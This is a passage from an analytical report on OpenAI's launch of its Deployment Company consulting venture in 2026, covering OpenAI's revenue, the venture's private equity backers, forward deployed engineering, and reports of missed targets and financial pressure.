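# OpenAI's enterprise revenue push and the financial pressures behind the Deployment Company

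## OpenAI's business and the launch of the Deployment Company

The OpenAI Deployment Company, often shortened to DeployCo, sends engineers into large organisations to build AI systems and get them running. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched it on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion of initial investment and kept majority ownership and control. OpenAI mostly sells access to AI models, and its possible reasons for moving into consulting have a lot to do with how it earns and spends its money.

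### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) divides the company's business into four parts: consumer subscriptions, enterprise products, usage-based APIs and advertising.

Most ChatGPT users are on the free version. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users, Converge Digest reported. Individual subscribers get more messages, stronger models and fewer limits. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026) listed US monthly prices of $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. OpenAI has since split Pro into plans at $100, $200 and $500, which differ mainly in how much use they allow, according to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

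Employers buy seats, each of which is one worker's account in a shared workspace that the employer manages. In late November 2026 OpenAI charged $20 a month for a standard seat billed annually, or $25 billed monthly. A premium seat, which has higher limits, cost $100 or $125 a month on the same billing terms. A firm with 50 standard seats on annual billing would pay $12,000 a year. That plan covers teams of 2 to 200 people. Larger organisations negotiate a price for ChatGPT Enterprise, which adds tighter security, control over where OpenAI stores their data, and 24-hour support.

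Software developers and companies use OpenAI's application programming interface (API) to connect their own products to its models. A travel company, for example, could build a booking assistant that sends customers' questions to an OpenAI model and shows the answers under the travel company's own name. OpenAI charges for the API by use, usually measured in tokens, which are fragments of text about the size of a short word. In April 2026, OpenAI's APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute, according to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser (2026), in *The next phase of enterprise AI*.

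Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks itself instead of only suggesting code. In April, Dresser put its weekly users at 3 million. In June 2026, every ChatGPT plan listed in OpenAI's *Pricing* included some Codex use, starting with a limited amount on the free plan, and business customers could buy credits for more. OpenAI can therefore earn money from Codex through consumer subscriptions, business seats or usage charges.

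Advertising is the fourth part of OpenAI's business. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and planned to limit them to the free and Go plans. Most campaigns now use bids per click or bids tied to an outcome, such as a sale. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were reaching 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

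OpenAI's business runs on computing capacity in data centres, which the industry calls compute and measures in gigawatts of electrical power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), reported that compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in more customers and more revenue. The figures fit that, though they would look much the same if OpenAI had bought capacity to keep up with demand. Friar acknowledged that OpenAI has to commit to capacity years in advance, before it knows what its sales will be.

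### How to read the figures

Reports about OpenAI mix several measures that sound alike, and the gaps between them run to billions of dollars.

Revenue is what a company earned from customers over a stated period. An annualised run rate scales up a recent period, usually one month, to a full year. A company that earns $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if its revenue for the whole year was $6 billion. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, according to CNBC sources cited by The Daily Upside. That figure and Friar's run rate of more than $20 billion for the same year can both be right, because sales were much higher at the end of the year than at the start.

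The same gap appeared in the third quarter of 2026. Cristian Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, and that the company told investors it ended September at roughly $50 billion annualised. Four quarters at $10 billion would total only $40 billion. If the annualised figure is September's revenue multiplied by twelve, OpenAI earned about $4.2 billion that month and about $5.8 billion in July and August together.

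A run rate can also reflect an unusually strong period. Friar said the advertising business had a $2 billion run rate before the 2026 holiday season and a $3 billion run rate after Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that nobody could yet tell whether the higher pace would last.

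OpenAI told investors that its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so the costs it counted came to about $20.9 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With that pay included, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

Cash burn is the cash a company uses beyond what it takes in, and it can be far above or below the operating loss. If a company pays $5 billion today for five years of computing, its cash falls by $5 billion at once, but its accounts spread the cost at $1 billion a year. Share pay has the opposite effect because it is a real cost to the owners but uses no cash. Readers therefore can't work out from the $10.9 billion how much cash OpenAI went through that quarter, as 金融界 also noted.

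Investors agreed that DeployCo was worth $10 billion before their money went in, which is its pre-money valuation. Adding their $4 billion investment gives a post-money valuation of $14 billion. This is why Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) described a $10 billion venture and Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* used the larger number for the same deal. In an ordinary sale of shares on those terms, the new investors would own about 29% of the company ($4 billion of $14 billion).

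### Private equity firms and forward deployed engineers

A private equity firm raises money from pension funds, insurers and other large investors to buy companies or large stakes in them. It tries to make these companies, called its portfolio companies, more profitable and usually sells them after some years. They can be in almost any industry, from dental care to software, and many are mid-sized firms without their own AI specialists.

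A forward deployed engineer, or FDE, works inside a customer's organisation to build and run systems on the supplier's technology. The FDE learns how the customer's staff do a job, finds the relevant data, and writes the code that connects the work and the data to an AI model. An ordinary software supplier delivers a product and leaves this integration to the customer.

According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2026), a typical DeployCo engagement begins with a diagnosis of where AI could be worth most to the customer. The customer's managers and DeployCo then pick a small number of workflows, such as handling a certain kind of claim or order. FDEs design, build and test a system for each one, connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls, and put the result into daily use. OpenAI already had an in-house deployment team, and it presented DeployCo as a way to do much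 more of this work.

### What OpenAI announced on 11 May

OpenAI called DeployCo a "standalone business unit" that would also operate as an extension of OpenAI, with its engineers in close contact with OpenAI's researchers and product teams. *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro*, a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, described DeployCo as a joint venture with private equity backing. OpenAI said DeployCo would spend the initial investment of more than $4 billion on expanding its operations and buying other firms.

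The money came with 19 partners, whom OpenAI grouped by role.

| Role | Firms that OpenAI named |
|---|---|
| Lead partner | TPG |
| Co-lead founding partners | Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Founding partners | B Capital, BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus, WCAS |
| Consulting and systems integration firms | Bain & Company, Capgemini, McKinsey & Company |

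TPG and the three co-leads are large investment firms with private equity businesses. BBVA is a Spanish bank and Goldman Sachs is an American one. Bain & Company is a consultancy, separate from Bain Capital. Capgemini does consulting and systems integration, which means making software from different suppliers work together.

The table has 15 names, which leaves four partners that OpenAI did not identify. *BBVA's Founding Partnership in the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026), from BBVA's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, lists the same 15. One of the unidentified four may be Dragoneer, an investment firm that *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture* (Chowdhry, 2026) includes among the backers in its summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI did not name Accenture or Boston Consulting Group as investors in DeployCo, although both were already helping its customers install its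 products, alongside McKinsey and Capgemini, under a programme called Frontier Alliances.

OpenAI said that its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and that the consultancies and integrators work with many thousands more. Axios reported that OpenAI had guaranteed the investors a minimum return of 17.5%, which OpenAI did not mention.

On the same day OpenAI announced an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm whose clients include the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. Tomoro would add about 150 FDEs and other deployment specialists. The deal still needed regulatory approval, and OpenAI expected to complete it "in the coming months", although some outlets, including Axios, reported that it had already bought the firm. OpenAI promised experienced engineers "from day one" before the deal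 had closed.

### The sequence of events

The venture took at least eight weeks to go from advanced talks to launch, and OpenAI was doing much else during that time.

- 16 March 2026: OpenAI was in advanced talks with TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital about a joint venture to spread the use of its software, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026). The terms under discussion were already a pre-money valuation of roughly $10 billion and about $4 billion from the investors.
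- 8 April: Dresser wrote that enterprise revenue, meaning revenue from organisations as opposed to individual consumers, made up more than 40% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI had given the same share when it announced a funding round on 31 March.
- 22 April: OpenAI would commit up to $1.5 billion of its own to the venture, beginning with $500 million, according to a Financial Times report that Quartz (2026) relayed. The investors expected to close the funding in early May.
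- 27 April: The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for new users and sales, a story that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarised that night. Earlier the same day, as Roytburg (2026) noted, a court in Oakland, California, had seated the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.
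- 28 April: The trial opened. Musk and Altman were fighting over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking company, as Reuters' *OpenAI trial pitting Elon Musk against Sam Altman kicks off* (2026) explained. The jurors expected three weeks of testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026), a period that took in the date of DeployCo's launch.
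- 4 May: OpenAI had closed the funding with 19 investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival in selling AI to businesses, announced a similar venture the same day. It was worth $1.5 billion and had Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs among its investors, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) reported. Goldman Sachs thus backed both.
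- 11 May: OpenAI launched DeployCo and announced the agreement to buy Tomoro.

There are three main explanations for the launch. OpenAI's own is that its models can do more than most businesses know how to use, and that those businesses want engineers to help them. The second is that OpenAI needed more revenue from businesses soon, because it had heavy losses, had missed targets and faced large computing bills. The third is that OpenAI offered private equity firms generous terms to gain a sales channel into the companies they own.

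## OpenAI's argument that businesses need help putting AI to work

OpenAI made much of its case for DeployCo a month before the launch, in the April note by its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. After her first 90 days in the job and meetings with hundreds of customers, Dresser wrote that businesses had moved past experimenting with AI and now wanted to know how to use it across the company and in each employee's daily work.

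### The capability overhang

Dresser attributed the problem to a "capability overhang", OpenAI's term for the idea that AI models can already do far more than most people and companies use them for. For example, a law firm might pay for a model that can check 400 contracts for risky clauses, while its lawyers mostly use it to tidy up emails. A better model would do little for that firm. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) had already identified the main obstacle as customers' organisational readiness and ability to carry out the change. Friar, the finance chief, made a similar point in January, saying that companies had only lightly built advanced tools into their work (Fortune, 2026).

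OpenAI measures the overhang by comparing heavy users with typical ones, as it explained in *Ending the Capability Overhang*. The typical heavy user relies on about seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the typical user, according to OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang*. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compared the top 10% of business customers by AI usage with the middle 10%. The top group generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many by the summer.

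These figures show that some customers use AI much more than others, but they don't show that the others are missing out. In June, Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT. A firm with many programmers could therefore land in the top group because coding agents write a lot of text. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treats people who use more reasoning as more productive, and that OpenAI would benefit most if everyone used more. OpenAI concedes part of this in *From assistance to execution*, which calls the token count a proxy for depth of use. But token counts can't measure the overhang as OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* defines it, which is the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it.

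### From ChatGPT at home to a contract at work

Dresser argued that OpenAI's consumer success gives it an advantage in closing the gap. With 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, many employees already knew how it worked before their employer bought it. An employer could then spend less effort introducing it, and staff could hand tedious tasks to it sooner.

Friar (2026) repeated the argument in September in *The Work Now Within Reach*, by which time OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million business customers. Friar added that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. These figures are evidence that individuals find more uses for ChatGPT over time, but they don't cover whether those users' employers then sign contracts.

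Familiarity also helps more with some products than with others. An employee who uses ChatGPT at home can use it at work right away. But an agent that settles insurance claims needs access to the insurer's records, rules about what it may approve, and someone to check its work for mistakes, none of which comes from knowing how to use a chatbot.

OpenAI's product for that harder job is Frontier, a platform for large companies to build, run and manage all their agents. OpenAI (2026) introduced it on 5 February. Dresser wrote that customers were tired of buying separate AI tools that don't work together, and wanted one system connected to their internal software and outside data, with the right permissions. A company with separate tools may have to connect each one to its customer database and decide what data each can access. Frontier is supposed to let agents work across a company's systems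 under common controls. Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) pointed to competition as another motive, as OpenAI's rivals were gaining ground with business customers.

Dresser promised employees a "superapp" that would combine ChatGPT, Codex and an agent that browses the web, so they would not have to deal with Frontier directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed the same plan in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, which noted that the company had just given up on video generation. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work. Latent Space's *Codex from 0 to 10M Users* (2026) covers its development. Friar's September article still listed ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex as separate products, so the merger was incomplete at best.

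The last part of the plan was help from the four Frontier Alliances consultancies and from technology companies such as Amazon Web Services, Databricks and Snowflake, which already store or process much of the customers' data. Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices* that consultancies have built large AI businesses but struggle to keep up with the technology. OpenAI's engineers are supposed to keep them current. The Decoder was unsure how the two sides would divide the work, since they could compete for the same contracts.

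In April, Dresser described all this as a "scalable foundation" that OpenAI had built from its work with hundreds of large companies. DeployCo's web page, OpenAI's *Forward deployed engineers bringing AI to enterprises*, describes a more laborious approach, in which engineers build custom systems instead of starting from a general product. The two descriptions can both be true if Frontier supplies the parts that every customer needs and engineers build the rest. DeployCo's costs would then depend heavily on how much the engineers have to build.

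### What happens in an engagement

The launch announcement only outlined DeployCo's method. Colin Jarvis, who leads forward deployed engineering at OpenAI, described its engineers' methods more fully in *What forward deployed engineering means at OpenAI*. OpenAI's *AI Adoption* page dates that article to 22 October 2026, and 华尔街见闻 published a full Chinese translation in *在OpenAI当FDE是什么体验？*.

An engagement starts with the diagnostic, in which engineers spend time with managers and staff to find out which decisions are slow, which information is hard to access, and which work is repetitive. In an interview with Md Nur in *Double-clicking on why forward deployed engineers will be key for agentic AI*, Jarvis said that the starting point is usually a business problem, not a model.

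The customer and the engineers then choose a few workflows. Jarvis argues for keeping the number small because every AI project needs access to data, tests, oversight and a way to run the agents. A company that starts twenty minor projects may build all of these twenty times. If it starts with one or two important projects, managers are more likely to back them, and later projects can reuse what was built.

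Next, the engineers map each step of the chosen workflow and build early prototypes with the people who will use the system. They agree with the customer on the result the system must achieve but leave the design open, so they can abandon an approach that fails or that users dislike.

Testing relies on evaluations, or "evals", which are sets of test cases with an agreed standard for a good answer. In mid-2025 OpenAI sent about 15 engineers to a large semiconductor company to work on verification, the checking of a chip's design, which can make up as much as 70% of the work on a project. Some of the engineers had joined OpenAI only days earlier and had never worked on chips. They studied chip design in their spare time and wrote evals with the customer's engineers to see whether the AI could produce useful tests and correctly diagnose faults.

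The last step is production, meaning daily work instead of a trial, with the system connected to the customer's data and controls. At the semiconductor company, more than ten uses of AI reached production within three to six months, though only early users had them at that point. Jarvis reported that the AI cut the time needed to generate one type of test by about 48%, and cut some debugging from weeks to hours. In the interview with Md Nur, Jarvis described what looks like the same customer and said debugging had fallen from weeks to a few days. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and the customer is anonymous.

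The October article also complicates the original argument. Jarvis wrote of a "deployment gap" between what models seem able to do and what people can rely on them to do at work. Sometimes the model is good enough and the customer lacks the system around it, which fits the idea of an overhang. In other cases the model falls short. A large telecoms company wanted to extend its AI customer service from text to phone calls, but better engineering on its side would not have been enough, because OpenAI's model scored only about 60% on the most important evals. OpenAI's researchers improved the model's ability to follow instructions and use other software, and six months later it scored above 90%.

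Engineers who work with paying customers therefore also help OpenAI find out what its models can't do. Fournier gave this as one of the two reasons the team exists, and told The Decoder that OpenAI does not train on customers' data unless they explicitly ask it to. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer* lists feedback that changes product and model plans as a measure of success.

The approach comes from Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. According to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Palantir had more embedded engineers, whom it called "Deltas", than software engineers until 2016. Palantir was founded in 2003, so for more than a decade most of its engineers adapted the product to particular customers. This history supports OpenAI's case by showing that a company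 can start this way and still build a large software business. It also suggests that the custom work may take many years to shrink.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI's argument depends on the claim that capable AI does not produce results by itself. Some of the best independent evidence comes from software development, where AI tools spread early and researchers can track work from the first line of code to the finished product.

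In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. They measured coding activity in commits, which are saved batches of changes to code.

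| AI tools in use | Increase in commits |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | 40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Both of these and agents that work on their own | 180% |

The 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (the packaged versions that developers publish). Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any of the four.

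MIT Sloan reported that Demirer had heard of developers doing a day's work in minutes. The study's explanation for the small rise in releases is that people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when to publish. AI speeds up coding, but work piles up at the next stage.

The researchers estimated that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can replace human effort, is 0.25. This is low; at zero, AI output can't replace any human effort. Suppose that code (C) and human review (R) matter equally at one stage, and that both start at 1. Output is then (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3), which also starts at 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by only about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%.

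This supports Dresser's claim that companies have to change how they work. It also weakens OpenAI's measure of the overhang. If a near-tripling of commits brings 30% more releases, a firm that generates 8.3 times as many tokens per user may be getting only a little more value from them.

The study leaves out enterprise software and software that companies build for internal use, which is where DeployCo works. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026) comes closer, with data from 670 companies and more than 130,000 developers. It found that faster coding was not leading to faster delivery, and that most teams could not yet tell whether their spending on AI was paying off. Jellyfish sells software to engineering managers and stands to gain if they worry about this, but its finding agrees with the academic study's.

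Both sources are about software teams, so they don't show how often an insurer's or a retailer's AI project gets beyond a trial. The payoff is also harder to measure outside software. Even Fournier could not give The Decoder a general formula for the return on an AI project. Fournier said much of what customers were putting into production had begun only six to twelve months earlier, so the full benefit would show up later.

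The evidence that businesses struggle to put AI to work is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI's embedded engineers solve the problem. The engineers might help a company reorganise its reviews and approvals, or they might add another fast system that feeds into the same slow ones. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without them, but the successes Jarvis describes all come from companies that had them.

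### Custom work and profit margins

Critics take the need for so many engineers as a sign that the product is unfinished. Fast Company Middle East argued that every new type of business software starts with custom projects, and grows quickly only once a common platform replaces most of them. Its example is Salesforce, whose customer-management software became a platform when other companies began selling add-ons through its marketplace. AI has not reached that stage if engineers still have to map processes and clean data by hand for every customer. Tech Trenches' *When Your Vendor Becomes Your Competitor* called the new services companies an admission that businesses can't deploy AI without people to help them.

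OpenAI's products are not unusual in this respect. Amazon Web Services has announced a $1 billion organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. Anthropic's joint venture, now called Ode, has about 160 people on its engineering team, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Companies with different models have run into the same difficulty, which suggests that much of it comes from customers' old software, scattered data and internal rules. Fast Company Middle East's criticism still stands, though, because it applies to the whole industry.

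The financial worry is about gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Software costs very little to provide to another customer once it is written, but a consulting firm that takes on twice as many projects needs roughly twice as many people. Fore (2026), in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley*, put the pay for forward deployed engineers at more than $188,000 a year, so 150 of them would cost about $28 million a year in pay alone.

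AI models don't have the economics of ordinary software either, because OpenAI has to pay for the computing power used in every answer. The Synthesis' *The Deploy* argues that deployment work could therefore be more profitable than running models, and more predictable because customers sign contracts for it. It would be more profitable only if DeployCo could charge well above what its engineers cost, and DeployCo has to compete with the big consultancies and Anthropic's venture.

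OpenAI could also accept thin margins on services if they lead to more sales of its models. In a job advertisement, OpenAI described its professional services business as "deliberately connected to product adoption". For example, if a customer paid $1 million for a project that cost $950,000 to deliver, OpenAI would earn only $50,000 on the project. The sale might still be worth making if the customer then spent $400,000 a year on OpenAI's models to run the finished system.

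OpenAI also responds that each project makes the next one cheaper. DeployCo calls this "build, prove, generalize" on its web page. At the semiconductor company, engineers spent months writing separate programs for each use of AI. When Codex improved, they rebuilt those programs around it and removed about 90% of the custom code. Jarvis also described an August 2026 case in which the first deployment took two months and extending it to a second team took one day.

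That is a large saving, but extending a system to another team is easier than starting at another company with different data and rules. The telecoms project is better evidence that work for one company can be reused at others, because OpenAI now uses the improved voice model for other customers.

Much of the saving at the semiconductor company also came from a better Codex, which other companies can buy without hiring DeployCo. Jarvis accepts this, and wrote that the engineers are doing their job properly if they make themselves redundant every few months. When one of them asked what they would do once Codex could handle work that had taken them months, Jarvis said to find a harder problem. DeployCo will have to keep finding customers who have harder problems and will pay for engineers to solve them.

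## The argument that missed targets and money worries drove the launch

Two weeks before DeployCo launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets and that Friar, its finance chief, was worried about paying future bills. The report suggests a different motive from the one OpenAI gave. OpenAI may have wanted engineers inside large companies because it soon needed more revenue from those companies.

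### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The Journal's article appeared on the night of 27 April 2026. OpenAI had wanted ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but fell short. ChatGPT had about 900 million in February, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the article. OpenAI also missed its 2025 revenue target after Google's Gemini chatbot grew quickly late in the year, according to Durán's *Tech stocks slide as report of OpenAI revenue miss rattles investors*. In early 2026 it missed several monthly revenue targets as Anthropic gained ground in coding and sales to businesses.

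Bloomberg Law also reported that ChatGPT was losing subscribers. OpenAI has to replace those who cancel before its subscriber base can grow. If, hypothetically, 5% of its 50 million subscribers cancelled every month, OpenAI would need 2.5 million new ones a month to keep the total the same.

The Journal's most damaging claim was that Friar had told other company leaders that OpenAI might not be able to pay for future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly. It also reported that directors had begun to examine the company's data-centre deals more closely and had questioned Altman's efforts to secure more capacity. Friar and other executives were trying to control costs, which at times put them at odds with Altman. Climateer Investing's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* (2026) reproduced the Journal paragraphs containing these claims.

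The Journal attributed them to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". They could be executives, directors, investors or advisers, and some may have had a stake in the argument. An executive who wanted OpenAI to spend less, for example, would benefit from a story about the dangers of spending. Dozens of outlets repeating the story would not make it more certain, because they were relying on the same article.

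OpenAI was not about to run out of money, since it had raised $122 billion in March, the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history. But the Journal reported that OpenAI could spend all of it within three years even if it met its revenue targets, and that some of the money was conditional, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*.

### The Information's reports about Friar

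The technology news site The Information had published a similar story three weeks earlier, on 5 April. It reported that Altman wanted to take OpenAI public as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, while Friar had suggested internally that the company might not be ready that year. The story's source was a person who had spoken with Friar, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*. Friar also questioned whether OpenAI needed to spend so heavily on servers, and whether its slowing revenue growth could support the commitments. Notebookcheck noted that Reuters could not independently verify the story.

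The Information also described Friar's position, which was unusual for a finance chief. She had stopped reporting to Altman in August 2025 and now reported to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business. Altman had left Friar out of some important financial meetings, including one about buying servers, according to *OpenAI's Q4 2026 IPO Might not Happen* (Friedman, 2026).

One detail from the same story supports Altman's side. Ed Zitron, a frequent critic of OpenAI, quoted The Information's finding that OpenAI's margins fell in 2025 because it had to buy more expensive computing power at the last minute. That gives OpenAI a good reason to book more capacity early, even if its finance chief worries about the cost.

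The Information had reported before the Journal did that ChatGPT was behind its goals for user growth. Two newsrooms described much the same problems within a few weeks, which makes the story more credible, though the same people may have talked to both.

### How the troubles could have led to DeployCo

The step from these reports to DeployCo is an inference, but there is a good case for it.

OpenAI commits to computing capacity years ahead and must pay for it even if the expected customers don't come. Its consumer business was growing more slowly than planned, and consumers can cancel from one month to the next. Businesses were the obvious source of steadier income, but Anthropic was winning many of them.

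DeployCo could help with this. A person who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT can switch to a rival in minutes. Switching would be much harder for an insurer if OpenAI's engineers had spent months connecting its claims system to OpenAI's models, because someone would have to rebuild and retest those connections. Each project could therefore bring OpenAI years of spending on its models. Outside investors would also pay for much of the expansion.

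Hunt noted in *Is OpenAI losing its shine?* that OpenAI had at the time abandoned a multi-billion-dollar data-centre deal in the UK and was shutting Sora, its video app, which used a lot of computing power. Hunt saw these cuts as a scramble to save money. Together with the plans for DeployCo, they seem to show OpenAI shifting its effort towards customers who pay more. The possible stock market listing gave OpenAI another reason to hurry, since new investors would want to see where future revenue would come from.

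The argument is weaker if it rests on the missed monthly targets. DeployCo would not have made up for a bad quarter, because it had to raise money, hire people and buy firms before it could do much work, and the semiconductor project that Jarvis described took three to six months to put its first uses of AI into production. OpenAI also had to spend some of its own cash at the start. The launch fits better with the worry attributed to Friar about whether OpenAI could pay for computing in later years.

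### The share-price falls of 28 April

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so investors sold shares in companies that depend on it. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, owned about 11% of OpenAI. Oracle had signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, and CoreWeave rents data-centre capacity to it.

Durán's New York figures are from the early afternoon. *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait* gave larger falls for Oracle and CoreWeave, probably because prices moved during the day.

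| Company | Durán | Roytburg | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | 9.9% | nearly 10% | almost 10% |
| Oracle (New York) | 3.4% | about 5% | 7.7% |
| CoreWeave (New York) | 2.8% | 7% | 7.4% |

The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, also fell by more than 1%. The falls show that investors took the Journal's article seriously, and how many other companies had come to rely on OpenAI paying its bills. They are not separate evidence that the article was right, because investors knew no more about OpenAI's internal targets than it reported.

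Musk's case against OpenAI opened the same day, and several commentators linked the two. Tech Brew's *OpenAI can’t solve this equation* (2026) called it a "no good, very bad week" for Altman. The Next Web wrote that the trial was examining OpenAI's governance and its leaders' credibility under oath just as investors were doubting its finances. The Decoder also counted Simo's unexpected medical leave among OpenAI's troubles.

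These commentators focused mostly on OpenAI's stock market listing. PitchBook, which analyses private companies, judged in its note *OpenAI* (2026) that a fourth-quarter listing had become unrealistic. Roytburg, Hunt, The Next Web and The Decoder discussed the missed targets alongside the trial, but none mentioned DeployCo, although Bloomberg had reported the investor talks in March.

### OpenAI's replies

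OpenAI called the Journal's article "prime clickbait" and said its businesses were "firing on all cylinders". It added that the mood inside the company was "incredibly positive". Spokesperson Steve Sharpe said the consumer business was bringing in strong revenue and the enterprise business was "in the best place it has ever been", The Next Web reported.

Altman and Friar said in a joint statement that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" and were working on it together every day. They called it "ridiculous" to suggest that they were divided or pulling back, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Data Center Plans in Question After Revenue Miss*. OpenAI had responded similarly to The Information on 6 April, describing the two as "fully aligned" on the importance of access to compute.

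Friedman objected that the joint statement denied something the Journal had not reported. The Journal had reported that Friar feared OpenAI could not pay for its computing contracts, and a finance chief can want more compute and still worry about affording it. The objection is only partly fair, because the Journal had also reported that Friar's efforts to control costs put her at odds with Altman, which the statement does contradict. But Altman and Friar did not say that OpenAI had met its targets for users or revenue.

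Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) reports an interview on 30 April in which Friar said OpenAI was meeting its objectives and saw "a vertical wall of demand". "We feel like we're beating our plan at the highest level," Friar said, but the business was too young to forecast every measure perfectly, so Friar did not want to claim that OpenAI had "hit on absolutely everything". Friar thus admitted that OpenAI had missed something, but did not say what. OpenAI declined to give Bloomberg its revenue figures, so readers could not check Friar's other claims.

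Gene Munster, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the Journal's story was probably true but that people were reading too much into it, since it left unclear whether OpenAI had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious "stretch" targets, and by how much. If OpenAI missed only its stretch targets, the Journal's sources and Friar could both have been telling the truth. For example, a company might base its budget on sales of $1.8 billion a month but set its staff a goal of $2.2 billion. With sales of $2 billion, it would miss its goal but beat its budget.

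Munster also said that OpenAI's computing contracts depended on its growth rate and would let it buy less if sales disappointed. By contrast, The Next Web called the commitments contractual. But it also reported that OpenAI had already cut its planned spending through 2030 from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, so at least some of the plan could evidently change. Munster was not neutral, because his firm, Deepwater Asset Management, held a stake in OpenAI.

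Later figures fit the milder reading. Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and that it was "on track" for its goal of $30 billion for the year. To reach that goal, OpenAI would need to average $8.1 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, and it made $10 billion in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credited Codex with part of the first-quarter result. In April, Munster had named Codex as a product that could keep OpenAI's revenue growing. Roytburg inferred that, if so, some of the weak months might date from before Codex's success.

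The missed user target also looks less alarming in hindsight. At 900 million users, ChatGPT was 10% short, but its audience had more than doubled in a year. By September, Friar reported more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI reached the target no more than about nine months late. Still, a delay can hurt a company that has already ordered computing power for the customers it expected.

### Musk v. Altman

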